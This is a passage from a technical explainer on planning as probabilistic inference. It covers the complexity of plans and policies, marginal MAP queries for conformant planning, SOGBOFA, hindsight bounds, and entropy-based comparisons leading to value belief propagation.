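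A looping plan can return to an earlier step, so it has no fixed horizon, and even a short one can run for a very long time. In the sand-castle problem, such a plan can keep trying until the castle stands, which eventually happens with probability 1. Evaluating a looping plan is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is true even with a single action whose outcome is certain, because repeating that action can carry out any computation that fits in that much memory. Finding a good looping plan is also PSPACE-complete.

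If the size of the plan is not limited, the planner may choose a different action for each of the $2^n$ states. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists is then PSPACE-complete for a polynomial horizon and EXP-complete for an unlimited one, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

The classes P, NP, PP, NP$^{\text{PP}}$, PSPACE and EXP form a chain in which each contains the one before it. EXP-complete problems certainly have no polynomial-time solution. Littman and colleagues note that the other classes could turn out to equal P, although few researchers expect this. The table compares their results, and earlier ones they cite, for the two kinds of model. The size limit in the first three rows is the length of the model's description.

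| What the planner looks for | Horizon | Model lists every state | Variables describe the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan within the size limit | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Conditional plan within the size limit | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Looping plan within the size limit | Unlimited | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any policy | Polynomial | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
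| Any policy | Unlimited | P-complete | EXP-complete |

Limiting the size of the plan makes the problem harder if the model lists every state, but easier if it describes the states compactly with variables. When the model lists every state, a full policy is about as large as the input, and dynamic programming can compute it one state at a time. A size limit forces the planner to use the same action in different states and work out where this does the least harm. When variables describe the states, a full policy may be exponentially larger than the input, so the limit rules out most candidates and keeps the answer short enough to write down.

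The jump from P to EXP for unrestricted policies arises partly because complexity is measured relative to the length of the input. A list of all the states is exponentially longer than a description by variables, so work that is polynomial in the length of the list can be exponential in the length of the description. Listing the states of a twenty-variable problem would move it to the easier column of the table without saving the planner any work. Liberatore similarly attributes the apparent ease of the listed problem to an artificial increase in the size of the input.

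### Very long and unlimited horizons

How the horizon is written also affects how hard the problem is. In binary, a horizon of one billion takes only 30 digits, but dynamic programming still takes a billion steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the best finite-horizon policy is EXP-complete if the horizon is in binary, even when the model lists every state. This settled a question open since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's paper.

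Balaji and colleagues show that, unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class, there is no general way to skip most of the steps by finding a simple pattern in the best policy. If the best policy always had a short enough description and produced a simple enough process, a program could try all such policies using only polynomial memory, and the two classes would be equal. Exact values can also take many digits to write. If a value halves at every step, for example, the number of digits grows with the number of steps.

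If an agent observes nothing and its plan can be of any length, no program can always decide whether some fixed plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. Boutilier and colleagues explain that although the number of states is finite, the number of probability distributions over them is not. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a good enough one if it exists, but may search forever if none does. With full observation and a list of states, a program can answer the same question in polynomial time.

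Partial observation also makes unrestricted planning harder. With a polynomial horizon, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the model lists every state. If it describes states with variables instead, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent with partial observations most likely can't execute the best policy efficiently in general, even after unlimited time to prepare.

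Under the size limit, the same two problems are only NP-complete and NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete, as they are with full observation. Littman and colleagues therefore think searching for the best small plan is more promising than searching for the best policy of any size. They suspect that dynamic programming, which works well when the model lists every state, will be less effective on compactly described problems because it doesn't focus on small plans.

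## Finding the best fixed plan by marginal MAP

A fixed plan assigns one value to each action node in a dynamic Bayesian network. A planner can therefore find the best plan by answering a query about the network called marginal MAP, which combines two simpler queries.

### Three queries on a Bayesian network

Liu and Ihler (2013), in *Variational Algorithms for Marginal MAP*, use a small example with two variables: the weather in Irvine, California, and whether Alice walks or drives to school. Suppose 60% of days are sunny, and Alice drives on half of the sunny days and 90% of the rainy ones. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

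| | Alice drives | Alice walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rainy | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A marginal query computes the probability of some variables' values by summing over the rest. The probability of sun is $0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60$. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) query finds the most likely setting of all the unknown variables together, here "rainy, drives", with probability 0.36. A marginal MAP query finds the most likely setting of some variables after summing over the others. For the weather alone, the most likely setting is "sunny", with probability 0.60.

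Taking the weather from the MAP answer would give "rainy", which is wrong. That answer also depends on Alice's habits. If Alice drove on only 70% of rainy days, "rainy, drives" would have probability 0.28 and the MAP answer would switch to a sunny day, even though the probability of rain had not changed.

In general, let $y$ stand for the variables we want to set, $z$ for the other unknown variables and $e$ for the evidence, meaning the values we already know. Marginal MAP finds

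$$\max_y \sum_z \Pr(y, z, e)$$

The names vary between papers. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) uses "MAP" for marginal MAP and "MPE" (most probable explanation) for what this section calls MAP.

### A fixed plan as the answer to a query

In a planning problem, the agent wants to set the actions, knows the start state, and doesn't know which states will follow. Let $G$ be the event that the agent reaches the goal. For any one plan, the probability of $G$ is the sum over all the runs of states that the plan could produce:

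$$\Pr(G \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \sum_{s_1, \dots, s_T} \Pr(G, s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

The best plan is the one with the largest sum, so its value is

$$V = \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{s_1, \dots, s_T} \Pr(G, s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

Khardon and Sanner give this formula, a marginal MAP query, for conformant planning. The max operator returns the highest probability of success. Replacing max with argmax returns the actions that achieve this probability, which form the plan.

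For the five-step delivery, the argmax is "load, load, drive, unload, unload". Four runs under this plan end with the box in Paris, because loading may succeed on the first or second attempt, and so may unloading. Their probabilities are 0.81, 0.081, 0.081 and 0.0081, which add up to the 0.9801 from earlier. A MAP query would count only the most likely run and give the plan a score of 0.81. It would give the same score to "load, drive, unload, wait, wait", which has no second attempts, so retrying does not raise a plan's MAP score.

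### Asking which plan led to success

Many inference programs expect every node to have a probability table, but an action node has none because the agent chooses its value. A common remedy is to pretend that the agent picks a plan at random, with probability $1/|A|^T$ for each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each plan if we learn that the agent reached the goal:

$$\Pr(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1} \mid G, s_0) = \frac{\Pr(G \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) \Pr(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1} \mid s_0)}{\Pr(G \mid s_0)}$$

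On the right-hand side, only $\Pr(G \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$ differs from plan to plan, so the plan that is most probable given success is also the plan most likely to succeed. This equivalence requires a uniform prior, since any other prior would favour some plans regardless of what they do.

*Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022) distinguishes forward inference, which maximises the probability of the goal, from backward inference, which maximises the probability of the actions given the goal. With exact calculation, both give the same plan. But the planner has to compare whole plans, and approximate backward methods often calculate a separate probability for each action, which can favour the wrong first action. Suppose a plan consists of two actions. If the first action is "left", one of the two possible second actions always succeeds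 and the other always fails. If the first action is "right", the plan succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the second action is. Among random plans that succeed, "right" is the more common first action, by 1.2 to 1, but the best plan starts with "left".

### Turning accumulated reward into a goal

If the agent collects rewards along the way, the network needs a goal node for the rescaled total reward. A single node with an arrow from every step's reward would work, but its table would double in size with each extra step. Wu and Khardon avoid this by using a chain of small nodes.

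They first give each step a true-or-false reward node $r_t$. Its probability of being true is the reward for that step divided by the largest possible reward for one step. They then add a second node $c_t$ for each step, which depends only on $r_t$ and the previous node in the chain:

$$\Pr(c_t = 1 \mid c_{t-1}, r_t) = \frac{(t-1)\,c_{t-1} + r_t}{t}$$

This formula updates a running average. Taking expectations and multiplying by $t$ gives $t\,\mathbb{E}[c_t] = (t-1)\,\mathbb{E}[c_{t-1}] + \mathbb{E}[r_t]$, so after $T$ steps

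$$\Pr(c_T = 1) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(r_t = 1)$$

The last node in the chain can therefore serve as the goal. For the employee who can work for 1 a day or quit for 10, the largest reward is 10 and there are five days, so a plan with total reward 14 makes the last node true with probability $14/50 = 0.28$. Quitting on the first day gives $10/50 = 0.2$. These probabilities are small but rank the plans correctly. If some rewards are negative, the modeller can first add the same constant to every step's reward, which raises every plan's total equally.

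### An example in which MAP picks the wrong plan

An agent has two moves. Its first action is A, B or C, and its second is left or right.

- A leads to a good state with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end.
- B leads to each of three good states with probability 0.25, and to a dead end with probability 0.25.
- C leads to one of two states with probability 0.5 each. The agent has to go left from one and right from the other.

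From a good state, both second actions reach the goal. The table shows the result of each query for each first action. The choice of second action doesn't affect these figures.

| First action | Runs that reach the goal | MAP score | Marginal MAP score | Probability of the plan, given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| B | Three, with probability 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.203 |
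| C | One, with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.135 |

MAP picks A because A has the most likely single run, while marginal MAP picks B, which succeeds three times in four. The last column uses a uniform prior over the six plans and ranks them in the same order as marginal MAP. An agent that could see its state before the second move would choose C and always succeed, but no fixed plan always succeeds.

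MAP's answer also depends on how finely the model divides up the states. Merging B's three good states into one would not change the agent's chances of success, but B would then have a single successful run with probability 0.75, and MAP would choose B.

MAP can still be a reasonable choice when there is little randomness. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the MAP value never exceeds the marginal MAP value, and that the two are equal if the start state is known and every action has only one possible outcome. Each plan then has only one possible run, so summing over runs makes no difference.

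### Why the sums have to come first

Changing the order of summing and maximising can change the result. For plans that start with C, summing over the two states first gives 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, so the maximum is 0.5. Maximising first picks the better second action in each state and gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, but this uses left in one state and right in the other, which a fixed plan cannot do. To score fixed plans correctly, the planner has to finish every sum over states before it maximises over any action.

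This order requires a lot of computation because of how variable elimination, the standard inference method, works. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying all the tables that mention the variable, then summing or maximising over that variable and keeping the resulting smaller table. The amount of computation depends on the largest table it builds.

For a MAP query on a chain of states, the tables stay small. The program can maximise over $a_0$ first, which leaves a table with one number for each value of $s_1$. It can then remove $s_1$, then $a_1$, and so on along the chain. For marginal MAP, it has to remove $s_1$ while $a_0$ and $a_1$ are still unresolved, so the new table has an entry for every combination of $a_0$, $a_1$ and $s_2$. Removing $s_2$ adds $a_2$ to the table. Once all the states are gone, the table lists every plan, with $|A|^T$ entries in total.

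Park and Darwiche prove that no valid elimination order avoids this. Some valid orders don't leave all the maximisations until the end, but for each of these there is another order that does and builds tables no larger. The difficulty isn't specific to variable elimination either, since marginal MAP on such a chain is NP-complete, like the fixed-plan problem itself, and NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete in general.

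Park and Darwiche measured the effect of the restricted order on 100 random networks with 100 variables each. When the program could remove variables in any order, the largest table had between about 4,000 and 500,000 entries. When the program had to remove 25 of the variables last, the largest table had between about 8 million and 34 billion entries.

### Searching for the best plan

A search program can avoid building the full table by constructing plans one action at a time and discarding unpromising beginnings. To avoid discarding the best plan, it needs an upper bound on how well any plan with a given beginning could do. *AND/OR Search for Marginal MAP* (Marinescu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to get this bound. The first is to maximise earlier than the exact calculation would, which can raise the result but never lower it. The second, which guides the paper's own search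 programs, is to split large tables into smaller ones and process them separately.

Maximising early gives bounds of 0.6 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C. A best-first search always explores the beginning with the highest bound, so it starts with C, where both plans score 0.5. It then tries B and finds a plan that scores 0.75. No plan that starts with A can beat 0.6, so the search can stop without evaluating any of them.

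Depth-first search follows one beginning to a complete plan before trying others, so it usually has some answer early. Best-first search takes longer to produce a first answer, but Marinescu and colleagues prove that it evaluates only the complete plans that any method must evaluate to find the best answer with the same bounds. This saves work because evaluating one plan means summing over all its runs. In their experiments, programs that alternated between the two kinds of search did best when time was limited. All their programs also use AND/OR search, which solves parts of a problem separately when they don't affect each other.

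In *Applying Search Based Probabilistic Inference Algorithms to Probabilistic Conformant Planning*, Lee, Marinescu and Dechter (2016) tested a depth-first program of this type on a block-stacking problem. A robot has to reverse a tower of two, three or four blocks in at most 20 steps without observing anything. Each attempt to lift a block off another succeeds with probability 0.75; otherwise, the block falls onto the table.

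The marginal MAP search found the best plan whenever it finished. A search that used MAP instead was faster but found worse plans, and a MAP method based on random local changes could handle longer horizons than either. Lee and colleagues also compared their programs with Probabilistic-FF, a specialised conformant planner that Domshlak and Hoffmann (2011) describe in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting*. Probabilistic-FF was quick when the plan needed only a low probability of success, but it failed at high thresholds, where the inference programs could still find plans. These problems were small, however, and the number of variables in the network grows quickly with the number of objects.

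### SOGBOFA: gradient ascent over actions

SOGBOFA is a planner for problems with too many states and actions to list. It gives up exact sums and replaces the search through separate plans with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction raises a score. Cui, Marinescu and Khardon explain the method in *From Stochastic Planning to Marginal MAP* (2018) with a problem that has three true-or-false state variables and three actions, of which the agent takes one at a time. If $s_i$ is the probability that variable $i$ is true and $a_i$ is 1 when the agent takes action $i$, the probabilities at the next step are

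$$s_1' = 0.7\,(1 - a_3), \qquad s_2' = s_1 a_2, \qquad s_3' = 0.5\,s_2$$

The reward at each step is the number of true variables. Suppose only the second variable is true at the start and the agent takes action 1. The probabilities become 0.7, 0 and 0.5. If the planner leaves the second action as a set of unknowns, the expected reward after it is

$$0.7\,(1 - a_3) + 0.7\,a_2$$

This expression increases with $a_2$ and decreases with $a_3$, so gradient ascent moves towards action 2, which gives an expected reward of 1.4. Choosing the second action at random would give 0.7. During the ascent the values can be fractions, as if the agent took each action with some probability. SOGBOFA restarts from random points because gradient ascent can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

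Early versions of SOGBOFA adjusted only the first action and assumed random actions afterwards. In *Stochastic Planning with Lifted Symbolic Trajectory Optimization*, Cui, Keller and Khardon (2019) adjust the later actions at the same time, which makes SOGBOFA a conformant planner. This helps most in problems where the agent has to look far ahead and a few random steps would make it impossible to tell which first action was good.

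The calculation is fast because it treats the state variables at each step as independent, which can introduce errors. Suppose two variables are either both true or both false, with equal probability, and the goal requires both to be true. The correct probability is 0.5, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25. Cui and colleagues prove that for a given choice of actions, SOGBOFA's estimates are the same as those of belief propagation, a standard inference method in which neighbouring nodes exchange small tables until their probabilities settle. Belief propagation is exact if the network has no loops when the direction of the arrows is ignored, but the network for a factored planning problem usually has many.

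SOGBOFA and Random Bandit were runners-up in the probabilistic track of the 2018 International Planning Competition, behind PROST-DD, which searches a tree of simulated futures. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) reports that about five points separated the three planners and that no planner came first in all eight domains. It also criticises the scoring system as unreliable when the best possible result is unknown, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. Still, SOGBOFA could handle the competition's large problems, one of which had more than $10^{11}$ available actions, partly because it never lists the actions. The competition did not test fixed plans on their own, since SOGBOFA carried out only the first action of each plan before planning again from the new state.

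Wu and Khardon later compared SOGBOFA with a backward version of belief propagation, which takes the goal as evidence and calculates the probability of each action. They ran both methods on 60 problems from the 2011 competition, without a time limit, to compare only the quality of their decisions. SOGBOFA did better. The two methods would agree if inference were exact, so the direction of the calculation matters only because both are approximations.

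### Using a planner to answer marginal MAP queries

Cui and colleagues also use the SOGBOFA planner to solve marginal MAP problems outside planning. In fault diagnosis, for example, an engineer may want to infer the most likely combination of broken parts from a machine's behaviour, without needing to know what signals pass between the parts.

SOGBOFA can't take such a problem directly because it calculates from causes to effects. The variables it sets must have no parents, just like actions, and the evidence must be a single node at the end, like the goal. Cui and colleagues therefore split each variable to be set into two copies, one with the incoming arrows and one with the outgoing arrows. A new node for each pair indicates whether the copies match, and a final node is true only if every pair matches and all the evidence has its observed values. The planner sets the copies with outgoing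 arrows as if they were actions and treats the final node as its goal. For any setting, the probability of reaching this goal equals the joint probability of that setting and the evidence in the original problem.

Cui and colleagues compared this solver with an alternating search program based on work by Marinescu and colleagues, and with Liu and Ihler's version of belief propagation for marginal MAP. The test networks came from a 2008 inference competition. The search program gave the best answers when half of the variables were maximised. When only 20% or 30% were, each sum covered many more variables, and the solver found good answers sooner because it never calculates those sums exactly. With enough time the search program will find the best answer, while the solver's approximation limits how good its answer can be. The solver also did better than Liu and Ihler's method, although Cui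 and colleagues ran that method without the restarts and gradual adjustments its designers had recommended.

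## Writing the closed-loop problem as inference

In the example with first actions A, B and C, the best fixed plan starts with B and succeeds three times in four. C leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The agent has to go left from X and right from Y, but a fixed plan cannot do both. Khardon and Sanner describe two ways to write an inference problem whose answer is a policy. The planner can have a separate action variable for each state, or it can alternate between maximising and summing.

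### A separate action variable for each state

The network for a fixed plan has one action node $a_t$ at each step. Suppose we replace it with $|S|$ copies, where $a_t(s)$ is the action the agent will take at step $t$ if it is then in state $s$. Choosing a value for every copy means writing out a whole deterministic policy, so the value of the best policy is

$$V = \max_{a_0(\cdot), \dots, a_{T-1}(\cdot)} \; \sum_{s_1, \dots, s_T} \Pr(G, s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0(\cdot), \dots, a_{T-1}(\cdot))$$

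All the sums are still inside all the maximisations, so this is a marginal MAP query. In the example, the solution starts with C and sets $a_1(X)$ to left and $a_1(Y)$ to right. The two successful runs have probability 0.5 each, so the policy has value 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the best fixed plan.

The drawback is the number of variables. The five-step delivery needs five action variables for a fixed plan but thirty for a policy, one for each of the six states at each step. The office robot, with 400 states, would need 2,000 for five steps.

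The probability tables also grow, because any of the copies may be the one that applies. With a single action node, the delivery's next state depends on 6 states and 4 actions, which makes 24 combinations. Six copies raise this to $6 \times 4^6 = 24{,}576$. Nearly all are redundant, because only one copy has an effect in each state.

### Alternating between maximising and summing

A planner can avoid this redundancy by choosing the action for each state separately. In the example, $a_1(X)$ affects only runs through X and $a_1(Y)$ only runs through Y. If $f(s_1, a_1)$ is the chance of success after taking action $a_1$ in state $s_1$, then

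$$\max_{a_1(\cdot)} \sum_{s_1} P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\, f(s_1, a_1(s_1)) = \sum_{s_1} P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \max_{a_1} f(s_1, a_1)$$

The left side requires comparing $|A|^{|S|}$ combinations of actions, while the right side requires comparing $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states. A fixed plan doesn't allow this step because all the states share one $a_1$.

Moving every maximisation inwards in this way gives the alternating form:

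$$V(s_0) = \max_{a_0} \sum_{s_1} P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \max_{a_1} \sum_{s_2} P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots \max_{a_{T-1}} \sum_{s_T} P(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) \Pr(G \mid s_T)$$

The planner evaluates the expression from the inside out, and each pair of a max and a sum is one step of value iteration. The planner records the maximizing action in every state at every step, and these actions make up the policy. In the example, the inner pair selects left in X and right in Y, each with value 1. The outer pair then compares 0.6 for A, 0.75 for B and $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ for C.

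Khardon and Sanner point out that this is no longer a marginal MAP problem, because the maximisations and sums must keep their alternating order. When the model lists every state, this order requires much less computation than the order used in marginal MAP. Variable elimination can remove $s_T$, then $a_{T-1}$, then $s_{T-1}$, and so on, storing only one number per state after each maximisation, so it never builds the table of all $|A|^T$ plans.

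They knew of no explicit study of such alternating problems outside planning. However, the same formula had appeared in work on influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and rewards. An arrow from one node into a decision node means the decision maker sees the first node's value before choosing. In *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, Liu and Ihler (2012) give the alternating rule for a decision maker who remembers everything seen so far, and describe marginal MAP as a "blind decision problem". In these terms, a fixed plan and a policy differ only in whether the diagram has arrows from the states to the decisions.

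### Maximising after the luck is known

A planner could also put every maximisation inside every sum, choosing the best actions separately for each way chance might turn out. It can't simply do this for each run of states, since the states depend on the actions. In the example, that would add up the probabilities of successful runs from different plans and give $0.6 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.35$, which isn't a probability.

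The sum has to cover luck that the agent doesn't influence. Let $\gamma$ specify what each action would lead to in each state at each step. For a given $\gamma$ every action has one certain outcome, so any plan either reaches the goal or doesn't. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_{\gamma} P(\gamma) \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \Pr(G \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}, \gamma)$$

This is the chance of success for an agent that knows $\gamma$ before it starts. Such an agent could always take the actions the best policy would take under that $\gamma$, so it does at least as well as the policy. The table compares the three orders in the original example and in a version without C.

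| Order of operations | What the agent knows | With A, B and C | With A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise outside all sums | Only the start state | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Alternate | Each state as it reaches it | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Maximise inside all sums | Every outcome in advance | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Hindsight adds nothing when C is available, because the policy already succeeds every time. Without C, an agent with hindsight can choose A whenever A would work and B would not. It fails only if both would fail, which has probability $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$, so it succeeds with probability 0.9. No real agent can reach 0.9, because it learns whether its first action worked only after choosing it.

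The 0.9 also assumes that the outcomes of A and B are independent, which the MDP doesn't specify. If B would work whenever A would, the hindsight value is 0.75. If A and B would never both fail, it is 1. The hindsight bound therefore depends on a modelling choice that doesn't affect the value of any plan or policy.

Planners use hindsight because a problem is easier to solve when its outcomes are known in advance. They draw several samples of $\gamma$, solve each one as an ordinary planning problem, and average the results for each possible first action. In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) found that a planner of this kind outperformed several probabilistic planners on many problems, though they give examples where it goes wrong.

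*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) has a simple example of how hindsight planning can fail. Three items arrive one at a time, and an agent may accept only one. It has to accept or reject each item before seeing its value. The first is worth 0.5 on average and the other two 0.45 each, so the agent should accept the first. But the better of the last two is worth 0.6 on average. A hindsight planner chooses as if it will know which one that is, so it rejects the first item and earns 0.45 on average.

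The hindsight value can be much higher than the best policy's value. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an agent that knows in advance how large every reward will be, but not which states its actions will lead to. It earns at most $|A|^T$ or $|S||A|T$ times as much as the best ordinary policy, whichever is smaller. For ten states, two actions and five steps, these limits are 32 and 100. In the paper's tree-shaped example, the ratio comes close to them.

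A fixed plan gives a lower bound on the value of the best policy and planning with hindsight gives an upper bound, so the gap between them limits how much a planner could still gain. *Hindsight Optimization for Hybrid State and Action MDPs* uses both bounds to choose actions in problems where some variables are continuous.

### The entropies of plans and policies

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues observe that different papers use "planning as inference" to mean MAP, marginal inference or marginal MAP, none of which finds the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. They compare these types of inference with policy planning by writing all of them in the same form.

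Their starting point is variational inference, which replaces a sum with a search for the best probability distribution. Let $f(s, a)$ be the product of the transition probabilities along a run if the run reaches the goal, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $q$ be any distribution over runs, including the actions. Then

$$\log \sum_{s, a} f(s, a) = \max_q \left[ \mathbb{E}_q[\log f(s, a)] + H(q) \right]$$

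The entropy $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ measures how spread out the distribution $q$ is. Logarithms here are to base 2, so a distribution spread evenly over $n$ runs has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits.

Action B shows what the entropy term contributes. Once the second action is fixed, B has three successful runs, each with probability 0.25. Spreading $q$ evenly over them gives an average log probability of $-2$ and an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. These sum to $\log_2 0.75 \approx -0.42$, the log of B's total probability of success. The entropy term accounts for there being three ways to succeed. Without it, the total would be $\log_2 0.25 = -2$, which is B's MAP score.

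Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that the same is true in general: the expected log probability stays the same for every type of inference, and only the entropy term changes. For MAP it is zero. For policy planning and marginal MAP it is

$$H^{\text{planning}}(q) = H_q(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H_q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

$$H^{\text{MMAP}}(q) = H_q(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ H_q(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) - H_q(a_t) \right]$$

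A conditional entropy such as $H_q(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know the state. The joint uncertainty about the action and the next state splits into two parts:

$$H_q(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) = H_q(a_t \mid s_t) + H_q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Substituting this into the marginal MAP entropy gives

$$H^{\text{MMAP}}(q) = H^{\text{planning}}(q) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ H_q(a_t) - H_q(a_t \mid s_t) \right] = H^{\text{planning}}(q) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} I_q(s_t; a_t)$$

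The mutual information $I_q(s_t; a_t)$ measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. It is zero for a fixed plan, because the plan already determines the action. It is positive if the agent takes different actions in different states, which a fixed plan cannot do, so marginal MAP penalises a distribution in which the action depends on the state.

The table applies these formulas to the example. The last three columns convert each total from a logarithm back to an ordinary number.

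| Actions under $q$ | Average log probability | Planning entropy | Mutual information | MAP score | Marginal MAP score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then left | −0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, then left | −2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C, then left in X and right in Y | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the second action reveals the agent's state, so the mutual information is one bit. Subtracting one bit halves the score, which lowers C to 0.5, the same as a fixed plan.

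The mutual information also bounds the loss from committing to a plan in advance. Marginal MAP's best score is at least as high as its score for the best policy's distribution. The logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's chance of success to the best plan's is therefore at most the total mutual information under that distribution. In the example, the bound is one bit and the actual loss is $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.42$ bits.

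A more general formula in Liu and Ihler's 2012 paper covers both entropies. It takes the full entropy of $q$ and subtracts, for each decision, the entropy of that decision given what the agent observes. If the agent observes the state, the subtracted term is $H_q(a_t \mid s_t)$ and the result is the planning entropy. If it observes nothing, the term is $H_q(a_t)$ and the result is the marginal MAP entropy.

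For hindsight, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derive an upper bound on the planning objective. It adds the mutual information between the luck at each step and the agent's state and action at that step, although a real agent cannot match its actions to luck it hasn't seen yet.

### Ranking the types of inference

Mutual information is never negative, and neither is the marginal MAP entropy. For any $q$, and also when each type of inference uses its own best $q$, the values therefore satisfy

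$$\text{MAP} \leq \text{marginal MAP} \leq \text{planning}$$

In the example, they are 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. Marginal inference with a uniform prior over plans also scores no higher than marginal MAP, since it averages over all plans instead of picking the best. In the example, this average is about 0.62.

If every action has one certain outcome and the start state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all have the same value, so a planner can use whichever is easiest to compute. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest that when outcomes are nearly certain, the quality of the approximation may matter more than the type of inference.

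Marginal MAP is the closest of the standard queries to planning, but it is also the hardest to compute. Unlike the planning objective, the marginal MAP objective written step by step as above is not concave, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Liu and Ihler illustrate the problem with two decisions that give a reward of 1 if both are "1", 0.5 if both are "0", and 0 if they differ. If neither decision can depend on the other, a search that starts with both at "0" gets stuck there, because changing either one alone reduces the reward to 0. If the second decision can depend on the first, its best rule is to copy it, and the first should then be "1". The best reward is 1 in both cases, so observation here only makes the solution easier to find.

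In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) apply the planning entropy to active inference, a framework in which agents also seek information for its own sake. They explain that plain marginal inference can assume luckier outcomes than the agent's policy could produce. Subtracting $H_q(a_t \mid s_t)$ at each step turns marginal inference into an objective for choosing a policy. In tests on three grid worlds, their full method did better than a version without this correction.

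### From goals to accumulated rewards

Inference multiplies probabilities, whereas rewards add up over time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues connect the two by scoring each policy with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[ \exp\left(\lambda \times \text{total reward}\right) \right]$$

where the logarithm is now the natural one and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product, which fits into the network as one factor per step. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the score approaches the expected total reward.

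Larger values of $\lambda$ favour risk more strongly. For example, a certain reward of 1 scores 1 for any $\lambda$. An even chance of receiving 0 or 2 has the same expected reward, but it scores 1.05 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.43 with $\lambda = 1$.

In the limit, the search for the best $q$ becomes a linear program that researchers had long used to solve MDPs. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities of each state and action at each step. The constraints require the probability of arriving in a state to equal the sum of that state's joint probabilities over all actions.

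### Value belief propagation

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use the planning entropy to build a variant of belief propagation called value belief propagation. If the model lists every state, one backward pass performs exact value iteration, and one forward pass gives the probability of each state under the best policy.

Value belief propagation is mainly useful in factored problems. It works with tables that each cover one variable, its parents and the action, whereas value iteration would need a value for every combination of variable settings. If a variable and its two parents are each true or false, and there are two possible actions, the table has 16 entries, however many other variables the problem has. The algorithm also never writes out a policy for all the states.

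However, the result is only approximate. The small tables have to match on any variable they share, but there may be no overall distribution that fits them all. The messages between nodes may also not converge. To help them converge, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues start with ordinary marginal inference and shift gradually towards the planning objective. They prove that a mixture of the two corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably.

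They also derive a simpler version that ignores some of the dependence between a variable's parents. In the limit of small $\lambda$ it is a linear program, so it has no local optima to get stuck in, and its value is an upper bound on the best expected reward.

### Results at different levels of randomness

To compare the types of inference, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 factored problems with random transition probabilities. The paper's $T = 4$ counts states, so the agent makes three decisions. Each variable and action has two possible values, and the only reward is 1 for getting one particular variable into the right state at the end. The problems are small enough to compute each type of inference exactly. The problems' randomness ranges from 0, where every action has one certain outcome, to 1, where all outcomes are equally likely.

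When randomness was high, value belief propagation gave the best estimates of the achievable reward and the best first actions. Although it is an approximation, it did better than exact marginal MAP, as did the linear program by a smaller margin. When randomness was low, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better than value belief propagation. The theory predicts this, because all three objectives then nearly agree and only value belief propagation's approximation error matters.

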